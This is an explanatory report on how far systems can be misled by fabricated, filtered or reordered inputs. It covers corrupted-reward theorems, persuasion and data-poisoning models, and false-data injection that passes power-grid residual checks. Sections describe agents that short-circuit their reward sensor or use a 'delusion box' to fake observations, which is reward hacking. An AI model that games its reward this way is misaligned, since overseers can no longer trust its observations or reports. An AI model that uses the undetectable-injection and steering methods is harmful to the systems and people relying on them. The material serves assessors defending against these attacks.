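"Epistemic closure" also has an unrelated everyday meaning. The blogger Julian Sanchez popularised this use in American debate in 2010 to describe political groups that no longer change their beliefs in response to outside evidence. A group can be closed in this sense whether or not its members draw the right conclusions from what they know.

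### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that learn what to do from a reward signal. They work out how much such an agent can lose when it can't tell two situations apart. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

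In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. The function can differ from state to state. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts from the start.

The theorem applies when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. In that case, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy available. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

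- **Reverse the true rewards.** Replace each true reward r with 1 − r.
- **Reverse the corruption to match.** If the old corruption function is C, the new one turns x into C(1 − x).

In the mirror world, the agent observes C(1 − (1 − r)) = C(r), the same as in the original, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.

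Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and m the least. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. In one world, each step of baking is worth 1 and each step in the shower is worth 0. In the mirror world, the values are reversed. A robot that spends x steps in the shower loses x in the first world and 100 − x in the second. An even split loses 50 in both worlds, and any other split loses more than 50 in one of them.

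The theorem assumes very little about corruption, which limits what it shows. If every corruption function is possible, observed rewards have no connection with true ones, so Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They use it to argue that designers should specify how the two are related. A guarantee that observed rewards are never wrong by more than 0.1 would rule out many of the mirror worlds. But they note that all their own examples would violate such a limit, because a corrupt state can look excellent and be worth almost nothing.

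Their Theorem 16 is more surprising. It concerns two agents in easier conditions, where only a limited number of states can be corrupt, an agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. One agent maximises the reward it observes. The other is a Bayesian agent that accounts for corruption by treating each observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible worlds that meet these conditions, both agents have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9.

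For the Bayesian agent, the proof starts after the agent has visited every state. Based on its prior and observations, the agent settles on a favourite state and keeps returning there. But the same observations could come from another world, in which the favourite has the minimum true reward of 1/n and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt in that world. The agent can't tell that it is there, so it receives a true reward of 1/n at each step when it could have had 1.

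This is a worst-case result. Averaged over the worlds possible under its prior, the Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could, so the result doesn't show that it is badly designed. A random fault has no particular tendency to produce the one world that defeats the agent. But a supplier who knows the agent's prior might be able to choose that world, so the theorem matters more for steering than for accidents. The same paper proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from enough other states.

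### Why more reasoning adds no information

It might seem that a system could expose a false input by thinking about it for longer. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on this. It uses mutual information, written I(W; X), which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W, measured in bits. Let W be the state of the world, X everything the system has received, and Y any conclusion it calculates from X. Then

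I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

The system calculated Y from X, so anyone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together therefore provide as much information about W as X alone, which is I(W; X). They also provide at least as much as Y alone, so I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X). Random choices during the calculation don't change this if they are independent of the world.

In the earlier example of the drain and the channel that might be stuck on "shut", uncertainty about the drain starts at 1 bit, and one report removes about 0.76 bits on average. Further analysis of that report cannot remove the rest. If each input is equally likely whether it is honest or fabricated, the inputs contain no information about whether they are fabricated, and neither do the conclusions the system draws from them.

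X includes what a system already knows, so a system that has learned what typical forgeries look like can use that knowledge as well as the latest message. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, include background knowledge explicitly in their version of the inequality. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to models that answer prompts. It proves that a model's answer can't contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does, however large the model is.

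Reasoning can still help despite the inequality, because a system may not have used all the information it has. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros that contains a single 1. The complete list fixes the position of the 1, but someone who has read only part of it may not know where it is, and reading further gives them better access to information the list already contains. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the position takes 10 bits of information. Reading half the list provides 5.5 bits on average, and reading all of it provides all 10.

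Experiments on language models show similar gains:

- *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures how much weight models give to evidence they already have. When three models answered directly, they treated a record of 64 observations as if it were worth 17 to 30. After a reasoning step, they treated it as worth 58 to 67, close to the true number.
- *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20.6 percentage points on puzzles about what is in front of or behind what.
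- *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. More reasoning reduced a small model's losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced its losses from poor evidence-gathering by only 3.0.

Longer reasoning can therefore reveal a contradiction that was already in the inputs, so what a system can distinguish depends partly on how much computation it has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string. An observer with unlimited computing power could recognise the output by trying every seed, but by definition no efficient test can distinguish it from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse,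 which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

An assessor should test a system with the time and computing power it will have in use, because within those limits the system may be unable to tell apart two situations that differ in principle.

### Whether longer reasoning loses information

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that reasoning in several steps worsens the problem. Its argument is mainly about debates in which copies of a language model respond to one another over several rounds. The copies see the evidence once, and each later round depends only on the outputs of the round before. By the data-processing inequality, the outputs can't gain information about the evidence from one round to the next. Shin suggests that the same limit applies to a single model reasoning step by step, and that longer chains therefore lose more information.

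The inequality holds under those conditions, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't meet them. A model normally produces each new word from the whole text so far, including the original evidence. The conditions would hold if the software deleted the evidence and kept only the model's latest output, which an assessor can check.

A step that maps different outputs to the same result, as a majority vote does, does not always lose relevant information, so Shin's further claim that it must lose information is too strong. If each output contains a finding and a random serial number, deleting the serial number merges many different outputs but loses nothing about the evidence. A belief state, as described earlier, can also discard most of the history without losing anything that matters for decisions.

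In the experiments, GPT-4o assessed 300 scientific claims under 16 different procedures. Shin scored each response by splitting it into separate statements and checking how well the evidence supported each one. Direct answers scored 0.349. One form of debate kept 88 per cent of the accuracy of direct answers, while its score fell by 43 per cent to 0.200. This is good evidence that debate can damage explanations without doing much damage to answers, but it doesn't establish that the data-processing inequality is the cause:

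- **The score doesn't measure mutual information,** as Shin acknowledges. Majority voting scored 0.006 because its output was a short verdict with almost no statements to check, although its accuracy was 0.536.
- **Adding retrieval to debate didn't help.** Debate with retrieved documents scored 0.204, slightly below the 0.213 of a comparable debate without them.
- **A closed procedure did much better than debate.** When the model questioned itself without going back to the evidence, it scored 0.308. A version that did go back scored 0.343, so access to the evidence made some difference, but the format of the debate seems to have made more.
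- **The score sometimes rose.** In a five-round debate it fell from 0.156 to 0.125 by the fourth round, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. Mutual information couldn't rise under the theorem's conditions, though a change this small may be noise.

A system could get a perfect score and still have been steered. Shin's theorem concerns information about the evidence the models received, not about the world. If that evidence is fabricated, a model that follows it faithfully will reach the conclusion the supplier intended, and showing it the same evidence again will not help.

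### Whether simplicity can break the tie

A common reply to Descartes is that simpler explanations deserve higher priors. A deceiver who imitates the ordinary world in full has to work out what that world would be like, so a complete description of the deception must describe both the ordinary world and the deceiver. One standard method halves the prior for each extra bit in the shortest description. If the deception takes ten more bits to describe, the prior odds against it are 1,024 to 1.

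This gives the system an initial reason to trust its inputs, and that trust may be right in most cases, but it doesn't help the system notice the exceptions. If the likelihoods are equal, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 even when the deceiver is real. As Zenil and colleagues put it, a simplicity prior is not a stream of observations about the particular world under study. Greater initial trust also delays the detection of an imperfect fabricator. If each reading shifts the odds by a factor of 1.01, the system now needs about 697 readings to reach even odds, compared with 462 before.

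Simplicity also does not reliably favour the true explanation over its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and who must explain that behaviour by a combination of goals and a way of pursuing them. A chess player who usually wins might want to win and be good at it, but the same moves would fit a player who wants to lose and is consistently terrible at losing.

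Reversing both the goals and the method adds very little to the description, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some wrong explanations are even simpler than the true one, such as that the player has no goals and just makes these moves. The instruction for constructing the mirror worlds in Everitt and colleagues' theorem is also short: subtract each true reward from 1 and adjust the corruption to match.

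The results also depend on the language used for the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol "0" and all the others are very long. They argue that their conclusions hold for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They conclude that an observer can't infer what people want without assumptions that observing behaviour alone can't provide.

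For a physical channel, the simplicity of a hypothesis is usually a poor substitute for information about the channel. "The gauge reads one metre low" is almost as short as "the gauge is accurate", and their length has little to do with how often pipes come loose. Maintenance records, the failure rates of similar gauges and knowledge of who would gain from a false reading give a better prior. All of these come from outside the gauge's readings, so for each dangerous pair of situations, the assessor should record which outside facts make one more likely than the other and who vouches for those facts.

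## Working out how far the system can be moved

If a system cannot tell two situations apart, whoever supplies its evidence may be able to mislead it. To judge how serious this is, an assessor needs to know which beliefs and actions the supplier could bring about, and what resources and how much control over the channel that would take.

Control engineers call the outcomes that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting point the "reachable set". *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from controllability, which requires an outcome to be reachable from every starting point. If the tank's gauge can transmit any depth from 0 to 3.00 metres, a single reading can set the controller's stored depth to any value in that range, whatever it was before. The number of reachable beliefs is therefore unlimited, but there are only three reachable actions: filling,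 draining and leaving the valves shut.

How far the system can be moved depends mainly on what the supplier of its evidence can do. Some suppliers can invent reports, some can only withhold true ones, and some can only decide when true reports arrive.

### Inventing reports

Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and a system gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. A head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so each reported head doubles the odds that it does, and each reported tail halves them. If the system treats every report as a real flip, ten invented heads raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent, whichever way the real coin is biased.

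A sceptical starting point adds little to the amount of invented evidence needed. If the system initially gives the heads-biased coin a probability of one in a million, twenty invented heads raise that probability to about 50 per cent, and ten more raise it to 99.9 per cent.

A supplier doesn't need to control every report either. Suppose the coin really favours tails. If a head counts as +1 doubling and a tail as −1, an honest flip contributes −1/3 on average. If the supplier replaces a random share s of the flips with heads, the average becomes s − (1 − s)/3, which is positive once s exceeds one quarter. In the long run, the probability the system assigns to the wrong answer then approaches 1, even when almost three quarters of its reports are honest. A supplier who can see the flips and change only tails needs to alter just over one sixth of all flips, because each change turns a −1 into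 a +1.

Other systems rank situations by plausibility instead of storing probabilities. A supplier can make a system that follows the AGM postulates believe any consistent claim. The supplier may also want that belief to survive later true reports, and whether it does depends on the whole ranking. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, works out which rankings a sequence of inputs can produce under different update rules.

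One of these rules, lexicographic revision, moves every situation that fits the input above every situation that doesn't, and otherwise keeps the old order. If the tank's inlet and drain can each be open or shut, there are four situations. A supplier can put them in any strict order with three inputs, by describing exactly the situation that should end up third, then the one that should be second, then the one that should be first. But no sequence of inputs can make the controller treat two situations as equally plausible if it started with one ranked above the other.

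Another rule, full meet revision, can make one situation the most plausible and all the others equally implausible, but it can't reverse a whole ranking. Four of the rules can produce any ranking except complete ignorance. Liberatore presents these abilities as things a learner may need, but an assessor should also read them as a list of what a supplier could do.

### Leaving out true reports

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses the same coin to show what a supplier can do with true reports alone. Someone flips the coin ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention:

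| How the speaker chose | What the report shows | Odds of a heads-biased coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips without regard to outcome | Three heads, seven flips unknown | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random | At least three heads | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Reported the first three heads | Three heads and six tails | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Reported every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

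The 59 per cent comes from comparing how often each coin produces at least three heads in ten flips. The heads-biased coin does so 99.7 per cent of the time, and the other does so 70.1 per cent of the time.

As with the channel that might be stuck on "shut", the receiver should condition on the fact that the supplier made this report. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. If the host always opens an empty door, switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

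A credulous receiver treats every report as if the supplier had chosen it without regard to the outcome. A supplier with a tails-biased coin can get ten heads from about 30 real flips, report only those, and move the receiver to 99.9 per cent without saying anything false. The supplier is limited by how many heads it can truthfully report, so with three heads from ten flips it can't move the receiver past 89 per cent.

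This limit also explains why a biased supplier's case can still be evidence. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that it is harder to make a convincing case for a false claim than for a true one. A heads-biased coin gives at least eight heads in ten flips about 30 per cent of the time, and a tails-biased coin only 0.3 per cent. Eight reported heads are therefore strong evidence of a heads-biased coin, even from someone who hides every tail, provided the receiver knows there were only ten flips. If the supplier could have secretly kept flipping until eight heads came up, the report is not evidence of either bias.

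Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has objected that reasoning correctly about filters is very hard. To update properly on a claim and the fact that someone made it, the receiver has to know why they made it. In the worst case, that reason depends on everything the speaker will say later. The objection applies to an ideal reasoner that considers every rule a speaker might follow. A practical system could consider only a short list of rules, as in the table, but it will go wrong if the supplier uses a rule that isn't on the list. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested finding out which filters doctors, lawyers and other groups typically apply. An assessor can do the same for a particular supplier.

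### Choosing the order and the moment

The order of reports does not affect the final odds in the coin example, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The order does matter if the system acts before it has received every report. Suppose it makes an irreversible bet as soon as its probability reaches 99.9 per cent. A supplier with a batch of 10 heads and 20 tails can deliver the heads first, and the system will place the bet before any tails arrive.

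A supplier who must pass on each flip as it happens, and can choose only when to stop, has much less power. With a tails-biased coin, the chance that heads will ever lead tails by ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, however long the flipping goes on. The cost of moving a credulous system to 99.9 per cent when the coin really favours tails therefore varies greatly:

| What the supplier can do | What it takes |
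|---|---|
| Invent flips | Ten invented heads |
| Leave out flips | About 30 real flips on average |
| Reorder a finished batch | A batch with ten heads, and a system that acts before the tails arrive |
| Stop a live sequence | Luck, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success |

Stopping can also mislead a receiver that knows the supplier's rule. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each point a one-sided speaker makes, because the speaker had at least that many, and fall when the speaker finishes. Suppose someone reads out all the heads from ten coin flips, in random order and without numbering them. After three heads, the receiver's probability that the coin favours heads should be 59 per cent. When the receiver learns that there are no more, it should fall to 6 per cent. A supplier benefits if it can make the receiver act before the list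 ends and the probability falls.

Many update rules also give more weight to recent inputs, so the order of the inputs affects even the final value. Take the controller that moves its stored depth one fifth of the way towards each reading. Suppose it starts at 2.00 metres and ripples produce five true readings of 1.90 and five of 2.10. The stored depth ends at about 2.05 metres if the low readings arrive first, and about 1.95 if the high ones do.

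### A receiver that knows the supplier's strategy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far a supplier can move a rational receiver who knows exactly how the supplier chose the evidence. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, the judge sees that choice, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

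The judge convicts nobody if there is no investigation, and 30 per cent of defendants if an investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this outcome.

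The prosecutor can't do better because a Bayesian judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to her starting belief, which is 0.3. If she convicts in a share c of cases, with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5 in each, her average belief is at least 0.5c, so c is at most 0.6. A higher standard of proof lowers the limit. If the judge required a 90 per cent probability of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of the defendants convicted. A judge who believed any assertion would convict all 100 defendants under either standard, because the prosecutor could say that each was guilty.

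The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor gains only because the judge has to choose between two actions. If she could set a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated. A designer can therefore reduce this kind of steering by making a system's actions vary gradually with its beliefs, where the task allows it.

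Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't alter a result once it is known. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a middle case, in which the official report is sometimes replaced by a message of the sender's choice and the receiver can't tell when this has happened. If the prosecutor can replace one report in five, he can still get 60 per cent of defendants convicted by making the official investigation stricter. If he can replace more than three in seven, he loses all influence, because too many of the people he accuses are innocent and the judge, who knows he has this power, never convicts.

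The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors used the best strategy, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so only 20 per cent of all defendants were guilty. An investigation designed for a guilt rate of 30 per cent would then fail, because only 37 per cent of the people it incriminated would be guilty and the judge would acquit them all. Keeping a system's priors and thresholds secret may therefore make it harder to steer, though a supplier who observes enough decisions may be able to infer them.

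### Whether people discount what is withheld

Economic theory predicts that filtering fails against people who think carefully about why a sender stays silent. Suppose a sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one.

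If receivers responded to silence by guessing the average, 3, senders with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 would also reveal it. Silence can then only mean 1, so withholding gains nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this prediction in laboratory experiments with a game of this kind. Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

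People in these experiments therefore fell between the credulous receiver and the ideal Bayesian. The senders predicted this correctly, so they could exploit it. Feedback seems to correct the error, but a system with one source often gets none because it never finds out what that source left out.

### Data as a control input

Some systems learn their update rule or policy from data, so a supplier can also steer what they become. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats the learner as a system to be controlled. The learner's current model is the state x, each training example is an input u, and the learning algorithm determines how the state changes. The supplier chooses inputs to minimise

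g_T(x_T) + Σ g_t(x_t, u_t)

The first term measures how far the learner ends up from where the supplier wants it. The sum adds a penalty for each input, which may reflect effort or the risk of setting off an alarm. This penalty is often the distance between the altered example and a clean one.

The tank controller that moves its stored depth one fifth of the way towards each reading illustrates the trade-off between the size and number of false readings. Suppose the valves are locked for maintenance, the true and stored depths are both 2.00 metres, and a supplier wants the controller to store 1.90. A single reading would have to be 1.50, which is 0.50 metres too low. With ten readings, each would have to be only about 0.11 metres too low. If no reading could be wrong by more than 0.05 metres, the stored depth could never be wrong by more than that, however many false readings arrived.

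Zhu suggests limiting an adversary's control over the learner as a general defence, and a guarantee like this would do so. It would have to come from outside the gauge, because a limit on how much each reading differs from the last would still let small errors accumulate. Zhu also notes two weaknesses of the approach, which are that real learners are usually too complex for the best inputs to be easy to calculate, and that attackers often don't know exactly how the learner works.

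The order of examples matters here too. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018), Lessard, Zhang and Zhu study a learner that adjusts its model after every example, so the effect of each example depends on the ones before it. The same mathematics applies to finding the quickest way to teach a student.

Later work has measured how much power a supplier needs. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) measures it by the number of tasks whose data the supplier can alter, the size of each alteration, and whether the alterations shift the data in one direction or only add noise. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) shows that a supplier can choose exactly where the system ends up. In one application, a defender corrupts the data of an attacker who is learning how to disrupt a machine, so that the attacker's algorithm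 learns a poor strategy that the defender picked in advance.

A supplier can sometimes steer a learner by altering a small share of its data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers a supplier who wants the learner to get one particular case wrong. If some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the learner can keep its error roughly in proportion to the share of altered examples. Earlier research showed that, without that assumption, a supplier can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100 per cent by altering about √n of n examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 examples out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Learners that make some random choices can avoid this result.

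These are worst cases over all possible data. For a particular dataset, a designer would prefer a proof that limits how much harm any permitted change can do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) formulates the search for such a proof as an optimisation problem. It covers suppliers who can alter a limited number of examples by a limited amount and those who can replace examples.

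*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) studies controller design when only some of the data are protected from tampering. It proves that a controller designed for the best worst-case performance gains nothing from the unprotected data. In the worst case, whoever supplies the unprotected data could send the same data whatever the real machine was like, so the designer would learn nothing about the machine from them. A designer who cares about average performance may still want to use them, since they may well be genuine.

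For language models, the control input is usually text. *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains that each prompt found to produce a particular output adds to what an assessor knows is reachable, while theorems can show that some outputs are out of reach. Successful trials therefore establish only a minimum for a supplier's reach, since a maximum requires proof. In the results the paper surveys for self-attention, a central component of these models, the theoretical limit on reach grows in proportion to the length of the controlling text.

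Cheng and colleagues estimate which outcomes a model can produce, using a method that doesn't require knowing how the model works. They divide the possible outcomes into N categories, try m randomly chosen input sequences, and record which categories occur. If a category has a probability of at least p on each trial, the chance of missing it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any such category is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 10 categories and p = 0.05, 104 trials are enough to find every such category with 95 per cent confidence. In their experiments, users' ability to control the output varied greatly between models and tasks.

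In an example from *Controllable AI* (2026), a user tries to change how formally the model Gemma3-4B writes. After five turns of feedback, most of the range of formality was still in the region the paper calls provably unreachable, and the paper concludes that no permitted sequence of inputs could get there. That conclusion is too strong if the proof rests on random trials like those of Cheng and colleagues. Their guarantee doesn't cover outcomes with a probability below p, and a supplier looking for an unusual input doesn't choose inputs at random. An assessor can use the method to find out what is easy to reach, but not to show that a determined supplier can't reach the rest.

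### Steering a robot on a budget

Rahmani and colleagues simulate a robot that has to avoid a hazardous cell while an attacker who knows its strategy changes its sensor signals. Each change has a weight, and the total weight of the attacker's changes can't exceed a fixed limit. The problem is to find the set of changes within that limit that gives the robot the highest probability of entering the hazardous cell.

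In their example, the first change alone produces more than four fifths of the extra risk that an attacker could create with any number of changes. An assessor who assumed that harm grows in proportion to the number of changes would greatly underestimate the effect of the first. Protecting the few most influential signals may therefore be more useful than protecting many others.

Rahmani and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This protects the system only weakly, because their software found the best solution for problems of moderate size, and an attacker doesn't need the best solution to do damage.

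### When the system supplies its own inputs

A system may also be able to control its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and changes the agent's observations in whatever way the agent has programmed. They consider four idealised agents that learn about their surroundings and plan ahead, and argue that three of them would use it:

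- **The reinforcement-learning agent** wants as much reward as possible, and the reward is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- **The goal-seeking agent** wants to achieve a goal as soon as possible, but its designers defined success by what it observes. It uses the box to produce those observations when that is quicker than doing the work.
- **The prediction-seeking agent** wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show a simple sequence that it can always predict.
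- **The knowledge-seeking agent** wants to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It learns nothing new from observations that it programmed itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing. Let the maximum reward per step be 1, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because the agent can receive at most 1 per step if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

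This agent can alter its reward signal without changing its other observations, so it may still know what is happening around it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau describe their case as a set of arguments rather than rigorous proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only a version that already knows its environment.

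Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that designers can avoid the problem by defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. He compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He can predict from his model of the world that addiction would damage his health and relationships, which he cares about now, so the pleasure it would bring is no reason to start. Similarly, an agent that wanted the tank's water to be 2.00 metres deep would see that changing the gauge wouldn't change the depth.

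Hibbard acknowledges that such an agent needs an accurate model. He points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. His proposal removes an agent's motive to deceive itself, but the agent still builds its model from its inputs. Someone else who supplies those inputs could make the model wrong, and the agent would then choose actions that the model wrongly predicts will have good results.

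## Testing whether consistency checks would catch false data

Once an assessor knows what a supplier could make a system do, the next step is to find out whether an alarm would sound before the damage is done. Many systems run a consistency check, but it compares the inputs with one another and with a model, not with the world. It can therefore detect false data only when they conflict with other inputs or with the model.

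### The residual test in power grids

Electricity grids use a well-studied check of this kind. Grid operators can't observe the state of the whole network directly, so they infer it from meters. In the usual simplified model, each reading is a known combination of the state variables plus a small error:

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n state variables, z lists the m readings and e lists the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout. There are normally more meters than variables, so the readings can disagree. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, which is the gap between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. An alarm sounds if the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

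Suppose two lines carry power to a town, with a meter on each line and a third meter on the total. The true flows are 30 and 20 megawatts, and the meters measure them without error.

| | Line A | Line B | Total | Best estimate of A and B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest readings** | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 and 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **One false reading** | 36 | 20 | 50 | 34 and 18 | 2, 2, −2 |
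| **Two false readings** | 36 | 20 | 56 | 36 and 20 | 0, 0, 0 |

The single false reading produces a residual of length 3.5, which a sensible threshold would catch. But the residual's three entries are the same size, so the operator can't tell which meter is wrong. When the supplier also raises the total by 6 megawatts, the residual becomes zero.

The algebra takes two lines. If the supplier adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

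(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as the old one. The false readings describe a grid that could exist, so no threshold can separate them from honest readings. In the example, control of any two meters is enough. A supplier with only the line meters could raise A by 6, lower B by 6 and leave the total alone.

Grid software often deletes the reading with the largest residual. This works for isolated faults but can fail when false readings agree with one another. If three gauges measure the same depth and show 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00 metres, the best estimate is their average, 1.67. The gauge showing 2.00 then has the largest residual, and the software deletes its reading even if it is the only correct one.

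### How many meters a supplier needs

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that errors of the form Hc pass the residual test. Engineers had assumed that bad readings would usually enlarge the residual. A longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), tested the idea on five standard models of grids, with between 9 and 300 buses, which are the junctions where lines meet. The largest model has 1,122 meters:

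| What the false data must achieve | Meters the supplier must control in the 300-bus grid |
|---|---|
| Any error, at the grid's weakest point | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen variable, with the others unchanged | Typically about 10, always under 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten variables, with the others unchanged | Up to between 55 and 140 |
| Any error, with meters picked at random | 30 per cent of meters for a 60 per cent chance, 40 per cent for near certainty |

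Four meters were also enough in each of the smaller grids. Each state variable affects only the meters near it, so a supplier has to make only those agree. An assessor should therefore count the meters that would contradict a particular lie, because the total number of meters in the grid is a poor guide to that count.

The longer paper also considers errors that don't fit the model exactly. Real meters are imperfect, so the threshold has to tolerate some residual, and a supplier can use that tolerance. In the example of the two lines, raising only the reading for line A by 3 megawatts shifts the estimate for that line by 2 megawatts and gives a residual of length 1.7, which passes if the threshold is 2. An error that relies on the tolerance has an upper limit, unlike an error of the form Hc, which can be any size.

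Liu and colleagues admit that the attack has several practical limits. A supplier would need to know the current layout of the grid. That layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and companies normally keep the information in guarded control centres. Many of the meters are behind fences. Experienced staff might notice that something was wrong even if the software didn't. The simplified model also becomes less accurate for large grids, so false data designed with it might have less effect there. These are good reasons to doubt that such an attack would be easy, but most of them concern secrecy, guards and staff, and the residual test itself provides no protection against someone who gets past those.

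### Checks that use change over time

Checking a single reading can't reveal false data in the tank example. The tank has one gauge and one unknown depth, so every reading fits some depth exactly and the residual is always zero. But if the controller knows how much water has entered and left, it can check whether the readings change by the right amount. The drifting gauge fails this check because its reading doesn't rise as the extra water goes in.

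Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly what such checks can miss when there is no noise. Let y(x, u, t) be the output at time t of a system that started in state x and suffered interference u. The interference is undetectable if and only if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

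To go undetected, false data must make the system's outputs match those of an untampered system that started in a different state. This is precisely what it means for two situations to be indistinguishable when the system's laws of motion are known. A gauge that has always read 0.50 metres low meets the condition, because its readings match those of an accurate gauge on a tank that started with 0.50 metres less water. The drifting gauge doesn't meet it, because no starting depth would make an accurate reading stay at 2.00 metres while the tank filled.

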